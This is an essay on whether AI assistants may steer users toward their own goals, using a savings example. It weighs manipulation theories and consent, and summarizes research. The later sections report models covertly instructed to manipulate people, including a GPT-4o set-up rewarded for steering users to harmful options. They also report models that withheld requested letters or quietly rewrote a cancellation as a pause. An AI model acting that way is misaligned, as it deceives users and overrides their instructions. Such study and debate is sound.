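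Sunstein grades choice engines by how paternalistic they are. One that only offers a menu of suitable options may not be paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one puts obstacles in the way of a bad choice, such as extra clicks or a question asking whether the person is sure. The most paternalistic kind forbids the choice or makes it extremely difficult. Sunstein prefers to keep people free to choose, but he treats this as a presumption that large internalities could overcome. This weakens easy exit as a safeguard, because the people who judge whether the internalities are large enough also decide whether exit stays easy.

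### Biased engines and self-interested designers

Sunstein grants that an engine might be crude or have biases of its own, and that its designers might care more about people's money than their welfare. Later research supports the concern about bias. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) adapted an experiment on human decisions to six leading AI models from three companies, which made choices on screen as a person would. Both defaults and social cues swayed the models. Reasoning before acting made them less susceptible to defaults but more susceptible to social cues. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that AI agents respond more strongly than people do to choice architecture meant for people. An engine that browses shops for a buyer could therefore pass on a seller's nudge as a recommendation.

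The danger from designers is harder to fix, because the knowledge used to help consumers can also be used to manipulate them. Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars. It produced ten techniques, such as showing a luxury model first so that the car being sold looks cheap, and quoting the monthly payment instead of the price. It added remarks about ethics, which he notes a seller could easily ignore. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) say that personalization is the main source of both the benefits and the harms of algorithms to consumers, and that unsophisticated consumers are the most exposed to the harms. These are often the people that choice engines are supposed to help.

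As a remedy, Sunstein would update consumer protection law for AI, restrict hidden fees and dominated options (those worse than an available alternative in every respect that matters), and have regulators scrutinize choice architecture for deception and manipulation. Such rules would catch a plan whose high fees bring no added benefit, but they would be less likely to catch an engine that always recommends whichever acceptable car earns the dealer the most.

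### Whether the chooser still knows best

A long-standing argument against paternalism is that outsiders know too little to choose well for other people. John Stuart Mill held that each person knows her own circumstances far better than any outsider, who has to rely on general presumptions. Friedrich Hayek argued that knowledge of particular times and places is scattered among millions of people, and that no planner can collect it. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) treats Mill and Hayek as defining figures in the defense of freedom of choice. He argues that choice engines can serve liberal aims by supplying information, correcting biases and leaving the final choice to the person.

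An AI system that knows more than people do weakens the case for leaving them alone, if that case rests on what they know. The Cosmos Institute, which runs philosophy programs for technologists, makes this point in *Brave New Nudge*, but objects that Sunstein uses only part of Mill's and Hayek's arguments. Mill also valued choosing for its effect on the chooser. And on this reading, a machine can't simply gather Hayek's local knowledge, because people produce it by trying things and living with the results.

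Predicting behavior is also different from knowing what is good for someone. A system trained on past purchases would correctly predict that the first buyer in the table will choose the gasoline car, but not whether she should. Judging that choice a mistake requires another standard, such as her stated goals or what she would choose with the figures in front of her. The engine can calculate fuel costs better than she can, but she remains the better judge of how much she minds a noisy cabin or a large loan. Sunstein's view is paternalistic about means and leaves ends to the person, so it is compatible with this division as long as the engine asks people about their ends and doesn't infer them from behavior alone.

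*Brave New Nudge* raises a harder problem for that division. Sunstein's engine aims at what a person would choose if she were informed and unbiased, but the engine decides what counts as a bias. Its recommendations also shape her tastes, which it then uses to estimate what she wants. After some years, its estimates may match her preferences perfectly, and no one could tell whether the engine had learned those preferences or instilled them. Letting her opt out doesn't solve this, because by then she would not want to.

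## The case against: when steering toward your own goal is still manipulation

Most philosophers who write about manipulation define it by how an influence works on a person, not by where it leads her. By such a definition, an assistant could manipulate the woman who wants to save even while steering her only toward the sum she named. Which of the five options in her case count as manipulation depends on the feature of an influence that a definition singles out. None of the philosophers discusses her case, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions.

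Suppose the assistant sets up the automatic transfer on its own initiative and tells her in a notice, which she can read or ignore.

### Going around a person's reasoning

In 2010 the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch published an early critique of nudging, which Collins quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*. They contrast rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons, with shaping her choices, which gets a result without giving reasons. Thaler and Sunstein would answer that something always shapes people's choices. Hausman and Welch grant that a choice no one deliberately shaped may be just as badly made, but they think deliberate shaping adds a wrong because it imposes one agent's will on another.

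They also consider whether anyone persuades by reason alone, since a speaker may win an argument because she has a soft smile or an air of authority. Even so, they see a huge difference in aim and attitude between trying to give reasons and trying to get a result. They accept that some shaping helps people choose rationally, so their objection probably doesn't apply to the reminder or the prompt to make a plan. The automatic transfer is harder to defend. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, observes that such nudges correct flaws in deliberation by relying on the mechanisms that cause the flaws. The transfer works because the woman will put off canceling it, just as she has put off saving.

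Wilkinson, a political theorist, follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz in thinking that manipulation perverts the way a person reaches decisions. He looks for a manipulative intention as well as a manipulative technique, which makes him slower to condemn. He writes that nudging is probably unethical when it involves both, the people nudged did not agree to it, and the benefit is not major. He says he would have been glad of an opt-out pension himself, since he took eight years to join a pension scheme. An assistant that sets up a transfer to help someone overcome her procrastination may lack the manipulative intention he looks for.

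Before his 2025 book on manipulation, Sunstein proposed a similar test in the article *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, which counts an action as manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The word "sufficiently" makes this a matter of degree. The prompt to make a plan engages that capacity most, since she has to think about what usually gets in her way. A guilt-laden message that arrives when she is too tired to think engages it least. The transfer falls somewhere in between, depending on how likely she is to read the notice.

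### Feelings that do not fit the facts

In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) describes manipulation broadly as a way of getting a person to do something she was not initially inclined to do. His more exact account, which he first proposed in the 1990s, holds that beliefs should fit the evidence, desires should fit a person's reasons, and emotions should fit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make her attitudes fall short of these ideals. Lying, tempting and guilt-tripping all count as manipulation on this account, because each makes an attitude worse.

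In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), he imagines a man, Irving, who has run out of reasons to give a woman, Tonya, for changing her plans. Irving might make her feel guilty for preferring her own plans, or put her in an emotional state that makes his plan seem more appropriate than it is. The savings message resembles both tactics.

But guilt is sometimes the right thing to feel. If the woman promised her sister half the deposit on a flat, a message that mentions the sister reminds her of something true and relevant, and some discomfort would be fitting. If nobody is counting on her savings, the same message makes her feel guilty over nothing. The assistant can read her calendar and her bank account, but neither is a good record of her promises to other people.

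A deeper difficulty is whose ideals count. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) classes Noggle's account as influencer-centered, meaning that it judges influence by the standard the influencer accepts. On this account, a mother who shames her son because she sincerely but wrongly thinks he ought to feel ashamed is making a mistake but not manipulating him. That seems reasonable in her case. But the bandit algorithm described earlier estimates only how often guilt works, not whether it is warranted, and its designer may never have read the message. The account could therefore imply that nobody manipulated the recipient, although she has the same complaint as before. One repair would be to ask whether the designer would think the guilt warranted if she read the message.

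On Noggle's account, the transfer isn't manipulative because it works without giving the woman a false belief, a bad desire or an unfitting emotion. It could become manipulative if, for example, the notice falsely stated that most of the bank's customers save this way.

### Influence that people cannot see

Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decision-making, and in their work on online manipulation they add that it exploits vulnerabilities in how the person decides. This definition underlies Susser's worry, described earlier, that people stop noticing the tools that arrange their choices.

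One of his examples comes from work by Ryan Calo and Alex Rosenblat on Uber. The company showed drivers a colored map of where demand was rising, with the exact extra fare in each area. In October 2015 it kept the colors and dropped the figures. Drivers had learned to follow the colors, and Uber could now encourage them to keep doing so without promising any particular fare. They could see the whole map but not that Uber was relying on a habit it had taught them.

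The guilt-laden message has the same structure. The woman can read every word, but she does not know that the assistant inferred from her calendar that she was tired and chose that evening for that reason. If the message admitted this, its influence would no longer be hidden, but it might also stop working. As the philosopher Luc Bovens pointed out, some nudges work best when people are unaware of them. The transfer, by contrast, is hidden only if nobody tells her about it.

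This account has trouble explaining open guilt trips. A father who sighs heavily whenever his daughter mentions moving abroad hides very little, and she may know exactly what he is doing and give in anyway. Most people would still call that manipulation, so concealment can't be all that makes influence manipulative, though it probably makes manipulation harder to resist.

*Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* sorts nudges into four types, according to whether they work through automatic or reflective thinking and whether the person can see what the nudge is doing. A disclosed default works through automatic thinking, but the person can see what it is doing, so it need not be manipulation. The paper also argues that nudges do not necessarily influence choice. This is plausible for someone who never thinks about canceling a default transfer into savings, but it creates a problem for defenders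 of defaults, because if she made no choice that anyone could have manipulated, she did not choose to save either.

### Methods chosen without regard to reasons

Klenk argues that manipulation is a kind of negligence, in which manipulators do not choose their method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. They need not lie, conceal anything or wish that person harm. He presents this as shifting attention from what manipulators intend to what they fail to do, and elsewhere describes online manipulation as "sometimes hidden, always careless".

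This account fits an AI system better than one based on the influencer's own ideals. The rule given earlier weighs an action's chance of success against a penalty. Neither measures whether a message helps the woman see why she should save, so the system will send a guilt trip on the same grounds as a truthful reminder.

Klenk's account, read strictly, makes even the reminder manipulative when such a system sends it. That seems too severe, since a clinic that phones its patients because calls work better than letters has not manipulated them. A more sensible reading would consider which actions the designer lets the system choose from. If the designer allows only messages that inform the woman or get her to think, choosing the most effective one does not disregard her reasons. The transfer is harder to defend because it works through inertia, which reveals no reasons to anyone, but the assistant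 could fix this by explaining the transfer and asking her.

### Where the verdicts split

The table shows whether each option is manipulative, depending on what one takes manipulation to be.

| What makes influence manipulative | Nothing | Reminder | Prompt to plan | Automatic transfer with a notice | Guilt-laden message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It goes around her reasoning (Hausman and Welch) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
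| It engages reflection too little | No | No | No | Borderline | Yes |
| It makes her attitudes fit the facts less well | No | No | No | No | Yes, unless the guilt is warranted |
| It is hidden and exploits a weakness | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Its sender disregards her reasons | No | Depends on how the system chose it | Depends on how the system chose it | Yes | Yes |

Everyone in the table agrees about the guilt-laden message, but not about how to fix it. The designer could make the guilt fit the facts, disclose the timing, or choose messages for the information they give the woman. They would all accept a message at noon on payday that said "You have missed three transfers, and you wanted the deposit by June" if the designer had picked it because it was informative.

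The disagreement over the transfer is harder to settle, because inertia changes what happens without changing what the woman thinks or feels. Philosophers who think manipulation works by giving people faulty beliefs, desires or emotions find nothing wrong with the transfer. Those who think it consists in influencing people without giving them reasons count the transfer as manipulative, because it works only through inertia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that disagreement over which influences are manipulative is nowhere more apparent than in the debate about nudges. Anyone who builds such an assistant therefore has to take a side on defaults, but has little excuse for letting it send the guilt-laden message.

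### Whether her own goal removes the wrong

There is a serious argument that none of this matters if the goal is hers. Hausman and Welch object that shaping imposes one agent's will on another, but the assistant is carrying out the woman's own will against her evening reluctance. Sunstein bases much of the case against manipulation on welfare, arguing that people know what is in their interest and that a manipulator is likely to move them toward what is in his. But she has already decided what is in her interest, and the assistant has adopted her decision. Sunstein also treats the rule against manipulation as a rule of thumb that can go wrong when the manipulator is well informed and cares about the person's welfare.

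The objection is that manipulation depends on the means used, even when the goal is the person's own. Suppose a woman wants to save money, and a friend who knows this tells her, falsely, that her employer is about to cut staff. She starts saving at once and reaches her target. The friend has served her goal but has still deceived her, and she would have reason to be angry. If a lie that serves her own goal can wrong her, so can a guilt trip, and the goal is not enough to excuse either. Noggle similarly says that nudges may benefit people and still be undesirable because they manipulate.

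The means also matter for a practical reason, even if all we care about is whether she gets what she wants. Saving is not her only goal. She may have good reason to skip the transfer in a month when her boiler breaks, and intentions change often enough that a goal she named in January may not be hers in June. An honest reminder leaves her free to notice this, while a message designed to get past her judgment will push her to save just as effectively when she has good reason not to.

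The guilt-laden message works only if the woman is too tired to question it. A defender could answer that people keep their resolutions through guilt, and that the assistant is only repeating what she would tell herself on the evening she overspent. That may be true of the message's content, but it doesn't explain why the assistant waits until she is tired, since a good reason to save would be just as good at noon. Choosing when to send a message isn't wrong in itself. Just-in-time programs also try to reach people when they are likely to slip, and a reminder sent while she is browsing an online shop gives her a relevant fact when she can use it.

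Because she wants to save, the assistant is not replacing her ends with somebody else's, so manipulating her into saving is a smaller wrong than manipulating her into a loan. Her goal may also help justify the manipulation, but it is still manipulation. *Judging Nudging* (Nys and Engelen, 2017), which defends nudges toward health, argues that many nudges are not manipulative and that those that are can still be justified, for instance when they preserve people's autonomy.

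Wilkinson's condition about major benefits suggests a limit to such a justification. In the invented figures for the woman's savings, the guilt-laden message was only five percentage points more likely to succeed than the prompt to make a plan. That is a weak justification for deliberately pressuring her when she is tired. The case is harder for a man with diabetes who wants to take his insulin but keeps skipping it, and who has not responded to reminders or planning. Many people would accept some manipulation there while still considering it manipulation.

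Using a manipulative message to get someone's permission also doesn't make the message acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. The assistant can still get the woman to set up the transfer while she is persuaded, as suggested earlier, if it persuaded her honestly. But if she agreed out of guilt on an evening when she was tired, she has not really authorized the transfer.

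### Google DeepMind's experiments

How tempting it will be to use manipulation depends partly on whether it works better than honest persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They distinguish process harm, which manipulation always does because it subverts a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the influence succeeds and leaves the person worse off. They can therefore measure how much a model manipulates separately from what the manipulation achieves.

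Each participant gave their view, on a scale from 0 to 100, on one of three subjects: a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements. About a third then read a set of cards that favored one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had covert instructions to argue for one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. Participants then gave their view again and faced two practical decisions. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and they could give up or stake some of their bonus money. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, which the researchers explained afterward.

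The table shows how many people switched to the side the cards or the model favored, among those who started on the other side. The percentages come from the counts in the study's appendix.

| Subject | Cards | Model with only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31 percent | 46 percent | 49 percent |
| Investment | 35 percent | 62 percent | 65 percent |
| Supplements | 46 percent | 41 percent | 55 percent |

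Conversation clearly beat the cards on policy and investment. On supplements, the model given only a goal did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health made it cautious and repetitive, and participants rated it less helpful on that topic.

To count manipulation, the researchers had another AI model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and vilifying a group of people. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when it was given only a covert goal. So a covert goal alone was enough to produce some manipulation. Yet on policy, the two versions did not differ detectably on any of the four outcomes: strengthened views, changed sides, petitions and donations.

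Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates does not reliably predict how well it succeeds. The policy results support that, but the investment and supplement results are less clear. Across the three subjects and four outcomes, the instruction to manipulate made a detectable difference in three of twelve comparisons between the two versions, one on investment and two on supplements. Each time it made the model more effective at changing people's views, but none of the detectable differences were in what people did. The researchers did not count manipulative tactics on investment or supplements, so the study cannot connect the extra effect to any particular tactic.

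In the policy conversations, appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in people's views, while vilifying a group and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more. No tactic was detectably associated with petitions or donations. If guilt works as badly for saving, the invented figure for the guilt-laden message is too high, and a system that optimizes only for success would soon stop sending it. But these are correlations, and the model may have resorted to guilt with people who were already resisting. A guilt appeal in an argument over high-speed rail also differs from one about a person's own failure to save.

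The counts are approximate. The judging model was 95 percent accurate on clear examples but only 57 percent accurate on a set chosen to be difficult. On a small sample of difficult replies, experts agreed with the model only slightly more than chance would predict, and with lay raters no more than chance. Experts on manipulation, like the philosophers, evidently find it hard to say which messages are manipulative.

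Participants had little sense of the covert goal. In the investment conversations, they rated from 1 to 5 whether the model's main priority was helping them make the best decision. The average was 3.80 when the model had only a goal and 3.82 when it had instructions to manipulate, although in both cases it was promoting a fund the researchers had assigned. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a system tested on Americans may behave quite differently elsewhere.

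### Steering against a user's needs

An earlier and much smaller experiment used a model that worked against the user. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, recruited 233 people through WeChat and Prolific. Each worked through three imaginary situations, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. For each situation, the researchers wrote the user's needs and four options, one that suited those needs and three that were harmful. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that looked like a scam, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but an expensive subscription.

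Participants rated the options, talked with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version was neutral. Another had a hidden aim and a scoring rule that gave it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful one, and none for the best option. A third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often people moved to a harmful option, including from another harmful one.

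| Decisions | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3 percent | 61.4 percent | 59.6 percent |
| Personal problems | 12.8 percent | 42.3 percent | 41.5 percent |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its abstract gives somewhat different figures for purchases, including 35.8 percent for the neutral version. In both sets of figures, the hidden aim had a large effect, and adding the list of tactics made no detectable difference. The neutral version moved people to the best option in 31.7 percent of purchases, compared with about 5 percent for the other two.

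When the model had the list of tactics, it rarely used guilt. Guilt trips made up 2.4 percent of its replies on purchases and 5.1 percent on personal problems, whereas linking the harmful option to pleasant feelings made up 29.8 and 45.8 percent. A ban on guilt-laden messages would therefore catch little of what this model did. Most participants found the manipulative versions helpful. On purchases, 13.2 percent of participants remarked on some sign of an ulterior motive when the model had only a hidden aim, compared with 28.9 percent when it also had the tactics. That difference was not statistically reliable, but the list may have made the model easier to catch without making it more persuasive.

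The situations were hypothetical and no one spent any money, so the figures are a poor guide to how many people such a system would harm in practice. The comparison between versions is more informative. In both experiments, it suggests that a hidden aim accounts for most of the effect and that manipulative techniques add less than one might expect.

### Manipulation toward a goal people hold

Neither experiment tested manipulation toward a goal the person already had. Sabour and colleagues gave people a set of needs and had the model work against those needs. Akbulut and colleagues assigned the model a side without asking what participants were trying to achieve. The model did strengthen the views of participants who already leaned toward its side. On investment, 49 percent of them moved much further in that direction after talking to the model instructed to manipulate, 42 percent after talking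 to the model given only a goal, and 17 percent after reading the cards. But a preference for one fund over another is not a goal that someone keeps failing to act on, and the woman who wants to save does not need convincing that saving is good.

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) comes closer. It studies assistants that act on what a user wanted before instead of what she asks for now. In an experiment with 360 people, the assistant had a history with the user that conflicted with an instruction to cancel something. When it openly resisted, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent were faithful to the instruction. In another condition, it wrote a letter that suspended the arrangement instead of canceling it, and 75 percent of people sent it, including 11 who said afterward that they had wanted to cancel. Open resistance kept some people from acting, whereas the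 altered letter changed what they did. An assistant that holds someone to an old savings goal could go wrong in the same way, by quietly rewriting her request to stop the transfer.

Yang's participants still did not bring their own goals to the study. To test the question directly, researchers could recruit people who say they want to save money but usually don't, and randomly assign them to receive honest reminders, guilt-laden messages or nothing. They would record how much people saved, then some months later explain how the messages had worked and ask whether people minded. If people who had reached their target still objected, that would be good evidence that manipulation can be wrong even when it serves a person's own goal. If most of them didn't mind, defenders of steering would have a stronger case than they have now, though people who reached their target would also be the most likely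 to forgive.

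## The consent view: steering that people order for themselves

On the consent view, the authority to steer a person comes from that person, so steering that would be wrong if imposed is permissible when she asks for it. A friend who hides a smoker's cigarettes at his request does him a favor, though a stranger who hid them uninvited would wrong him. Hausman and Welch object that shaping imposes one agent's will on another, but this objection is much weaker if the woman who wants to save asked for the automatic transfer herself.

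### Ulysses and commitment devices

The standard example comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he asks for release. He does ask, and they obey. Keeping a man tied up while he begs to go free is normally seriously wrong. His earlier order justifies it here because he gave it with a clear head, foresaw that he would try to take it back, and needed it only until the ship had passed the island.

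A commitment device is a way for people to restrict or penalize their own later choices. Some are strict, such as a savings account that releases no money before Christmas, while others only slow a person down. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao et al., 2023) describes the difficulty of choosing between the two for software that limits screen time. If people can dismiss a limit with one tap, they often do, but if they can't override it at all, they get frustrated and delete the software.

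### Who asks to be bound, and what happens

In the best-known trial, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 of its clients an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or balance the client had chosen. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was the main difference, but 202 clients (28 percent) still opened one. Women who were impatient about money now but patient about the same trade-off in the future were about 16 percentage points more likely to open one, which suggests that some people know they have this weakness.

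After a year, average balances had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients assigned to the offer than in a control group, a difference equal to 81 percent of what the clients assigned to the offer had held at the start. The estimate is imprecise, and the average gain was not reliably larger than in a third group, whom the bank's marketers had only visited and encouraged to save. But clients assigned to the offer were 6.4 percentage points more likely than the visited group to raise their balances by over 20 percent. Half the accounts never grew beyond the opening deposit of 100 pesos (about $2). Ashraf and colleagues call the effect on welfare ambiguous, since people may need money they have locked away.

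People may also want a lock for reasons other than self-control. *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary by the research organization Innovations for Poverty Action, describes a follow-up study of the account. Married women with little bargaining power at home spent more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances if the bank had offered them the account. Some may have been protecting the money from relatives. An assistant that assumes every such request comes from a weak will could misjudge what the person needs.

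People can also ask for commitments that don't suit them. *When Commitment Fails*, by the economist Anett John, describes another trial in the Philippines, with 913 people. Some could sign up for a plan of regular deposits and choose their own penalty for missing them. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails*, 27 percent did. Of those who signed up, 55 percent failed to keep to the plan and lost money. John suggests that many chose penalties too small to change their behavior. They understood the contract but may have misjudged how large a penalty they needed.

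Limits on phone use had much higher take-up. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults and gave some of them an app for setting daily limits on their other apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Most people could get more time after reaching a limit by "snoozing" it, in some cases after a wait of up to 20 minutes. Limits were optional, but 89 percent of people with the app set at least one that would have cut into their earlier use, and 78 percent still had one in the last three weeks of the 12-week study.

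Access to limits cut use of six tempting apps, including Facebook and YouTube, by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. About half of that time went to other apps. People evidently valued the limits, since they were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep them for three more weeks. But the surveys had walked participants through setting limits, and Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

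Commitment schemes can also work on people who never asked for them. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) describes a learning platform that admitted learners only if they had booked a session, so take-up was complete. The scheme reduced procrastination, whereas an earlier study of unenforced scheduling prompts had found no effect, although the two studies differed in too many ways for a clean comparison. On the consent view, the scheme's success does not show that the platform had the learners' permission.

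### What she has to agree to

Consent to steering should cover the goal, the means, the data used, the duration and how to end it. Suppose the woman tells her assistant in January to move $200 to savings every payday until the end of June. It may send her reminders based on her bank records, and if she asks it to stop, it should do so after a day. The table shows what this request would and wouldn't authorize.

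| Part of the agreement | What she authorized | What would go beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Saving $200 a month | Raising the target to $250 after a few good months |
| Means | A transfer and reminders | Guilt-laden messages |
| Data | Her bank records | Using her calendar to infer when she is tired |
| Duration | Until the end of June | Continuing in July without asking |
| Way out | Stopping a day after she asks | Ignoring her request or arguing with her about it |

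An assistant can easily get even the goal wrong. Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users, about half of whom were trying to change their use or planned to start within a month. Only about a third of their goals were about watching less, while about half were about watching different things, such as more educational videos. An assistant that responded by limiting their viewing time would often have pursued a goal they didn't have.

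Giving an assistant access to data also doesn't mean consenting to every use of it. If the woman connected her calendar so that the assistant could schedule her meetings, she hasn't agreed to let it look for the evenings when she is least able to resist.

The Philippine account shows why duration matters. Of the 62 clients who locked their money until it reached a target balance, six had reached it after a year, and the rest had no date on which they would get their money back. The bank released money early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but only with documents such as a hospital bill or death certificate. Ending an arrangement with an assistant by sending it a message is much easier.

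Consent must also be free, which is harder to establish when an employer or insurer is the one asking for it.

### January and March

Now suppose that in January she said only "Hold me to this." One evening in March she tells the assistant to stop the transfers.

The case for following her January request is that she made it for moments like this one. If a later "stop" always overrides an earlier request, nobody can bind herself through an assistant, which is something people in the phone study would pay for. Her March request may also be a lapse rather than a change of mind. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021), in *Not Now, Ask Later*, studied the logs of more than 8,000 users of HabitLab, a tool for spending less time online. Users typically started with demanding interventions and slipped into easier ones. But when the tool offered to save the easy setting, many chose to have it ask again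 on their next visit, because they expected to return to the harder ones soon. An assistant that treated the first request for something easier as final would have misunderstood many of these users.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a radical defense of the January side. He imagined a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his future estates to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. When he does ask, in middle age, she may feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her from it. But someone who wanted a flat in January and a holiday in March is still the same person, so the money is hers and she can waive the promise.

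The case for following her March request is that she may have a good reason to stop, such as a broken boiler, that she didn't have in January. Ulysses's crew knew that the song would make him ask for release, but the assistant can't reliably tell temptation from a good reason. She also wasn't necessarily thinking more clearly in January, since people make resolutions just after an expensive Christmas, when guilt and optimism are both high. Mistakenly stopping would do less harm than mistakenly refusing to stop, because she would miss a few transfers and could start again, whereas a refusal could leave her unable to pay the plumber.

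"Hold me to this" could mean "remind me" or "refuse me", and much depends on which the woman meant. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn the design himself. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and he was delighted. His instruction covered that request, and the refusal did him little harm. The woman's instruction was vaguer, and her own money is at stake. If she never said what the assistant should do when she asks it to stop, it should stop.

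### A cooling-off rule agreed beforehand

She can avoid most of this conflict by agreeing in January that if she asks the assistant to stop, it will wait a day and then stop without argument. An impulse will often pass in that time, but a need such as a broken boiler will remain. If she asks the night before payday, at most one $200 transfer will go through, and she can move it back. A longer delay would make sense for decisions that are hard to undo, such as cashing in a pension.

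The phone experiment used a similar rule. Keeping to their limits would have cut people's earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but the actual reduction was 22 minutes, mainly because they snoozed the limits. About 4 percent opted out permanently. Even a weak limit changed behavior, and people who needed a way out had one. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) argue that interventions should preserve people's agency and flexibility as far as possible. One option they discuss is requiring apps to include time limits.

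The delay has to apply to changes to the rule itself, or she could cancel the delay and then the transfer. The assistant also has to stop its reminders at once, because the day is for her to reconsider without its persuasion. An emergency exception should take effect on her word. She could abuse it, but having to tell the assistant something she knew to be false is some deterrent. The assistant can't invoke a cooling-off rule in March if she didn't agree to it in January.

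Letting people switch freely between modes may work better than a delay when little is at stake. Lukoff and colleagues had 46 people use three versions of a YouTube app for a week each. One opened on a search box, one opened on recommendations, and one let people switch between the two. People generally felt more satisfied and more in control with the switchable version, and it served their goals better. Searching for a video before browsing is a milder restriction than locking up money, so the result may not carry over to saving.

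### Assistants that hold users to earlier directions

Current assistants sometimes hold people to the earlier direction of a conversation without any such agreement. Yang tested six widely used AI models in conversations with a simulated executive about an employee he had removed. After ten rounds, the executive asked for a letter that went against the direction of the conversation, such as an offer to take the employee back. The models failed to deliver it in 73 of 270 runs. When five of the models received the same requests with no earlier conversation, they fulfilled all 130.

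Delivery rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 delivered the letter in 4 of 45 runs and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first, whereas GPT-5.5 delivered it every time. Of the 197 letters delivered, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, mostly apologies or softer wording. In a second scenario, a company founder decided during the conversation not to go public and asked for an email telling the board. The models wrote that email in only 9 of 90 responses. They withheld it in 45, and in 36 they wrote one that announced a pause or delay instead.

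A woman who tells her assistant to stop saving could therefore get a refusal, a lecture or a quietly altered instruction to her bank, depending on the model. The scenarios tested business decisions with a simulated user, so they can't show how often this happens with personal goals. But they show that developers shouldn't leave the choice between her January and March requests to whatever a model happens to do.

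Asking permission to comment is better than overriding her, but it also influences her. In the experiment with 360 people, one version of the assistant asked whether they wanted its view before it wrote their cancellation letter, and 37 of the 61 people in that group said yes. Only 61 percent of the group sent a letter, compared with 88 percent of those whose assistant wrote it without asking. Part of the difference may come from the extra step. Even without prompting, 43 percent of those whose assistant complied at once later said they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it. Yang concludes that the current instruction should prevail, and that assistants should pause to ask only when the stakes are high enough. A cooling-off rule fits this conclusion if the user has authorized it.

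### Where consent runs out

Consent works best when a person understands what she is agreeing to, and adaptive steering makes that difficult. The woman can read a description of the system, but not a message it will write in April from data it doesn't yet have. She could approve a list of permitted methods, with examples of each, and still might not know why a method works. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) attributes the progress of working adults who set goals with a chatbot to feeling accountable to someone. The method might stop working if she learned that no person would ever see her progress, but without knowing that, she only partly understands what she has agreed to.

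Blanket consent makes the problem worse. Suppose that in January she says "Do whatever it takes." Taken literally, this includes guilt-laden messages, but she was probably thinking of reminders and perhaps some nagging. A patient who tells a surgeon to do whatever is necessary has not agreed to an operation she would never have imagined. Evidence that most people approve of a method doesn't show that she consented to it. The assistant should ask separately about any method that depends on her being tired, ashamed or unaware of it.

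She might say yes. Some people hire trainers to shout at them, and she could read a few sample messages and ask for them on evenings when she is likely to overspend. She would then know about the timing, and nobody would be imposing their will on her. Someone who accepts Noggle's account could still say that the messages make her feel guilt that the facts don't warrant. But if manipulation has to wrong a person, her informed request makes it hard to call the messages manipulative, at least until she withdraws it. The consent view is most persuasive in this case because it explains why messages that would be intrusive from a bank can be helpful from an assistant she instructed to send them.

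Deception is a special case because she can't approve a particular lie and still be taken in by it. She can only consent to a kind of lie, as someone does when he asks a relative to set his clock a few minutes fast without telling him how many. The woman could likewise ask her assistant to understate her bank balance so that she spends less. But then she couldn't rely on any balance it gave her, and she might turn down a repair that she could afford. By contrast, volunteers in a drug trial consent only to not knowing whether they are taking a placebo, and nobody has to lie to them.

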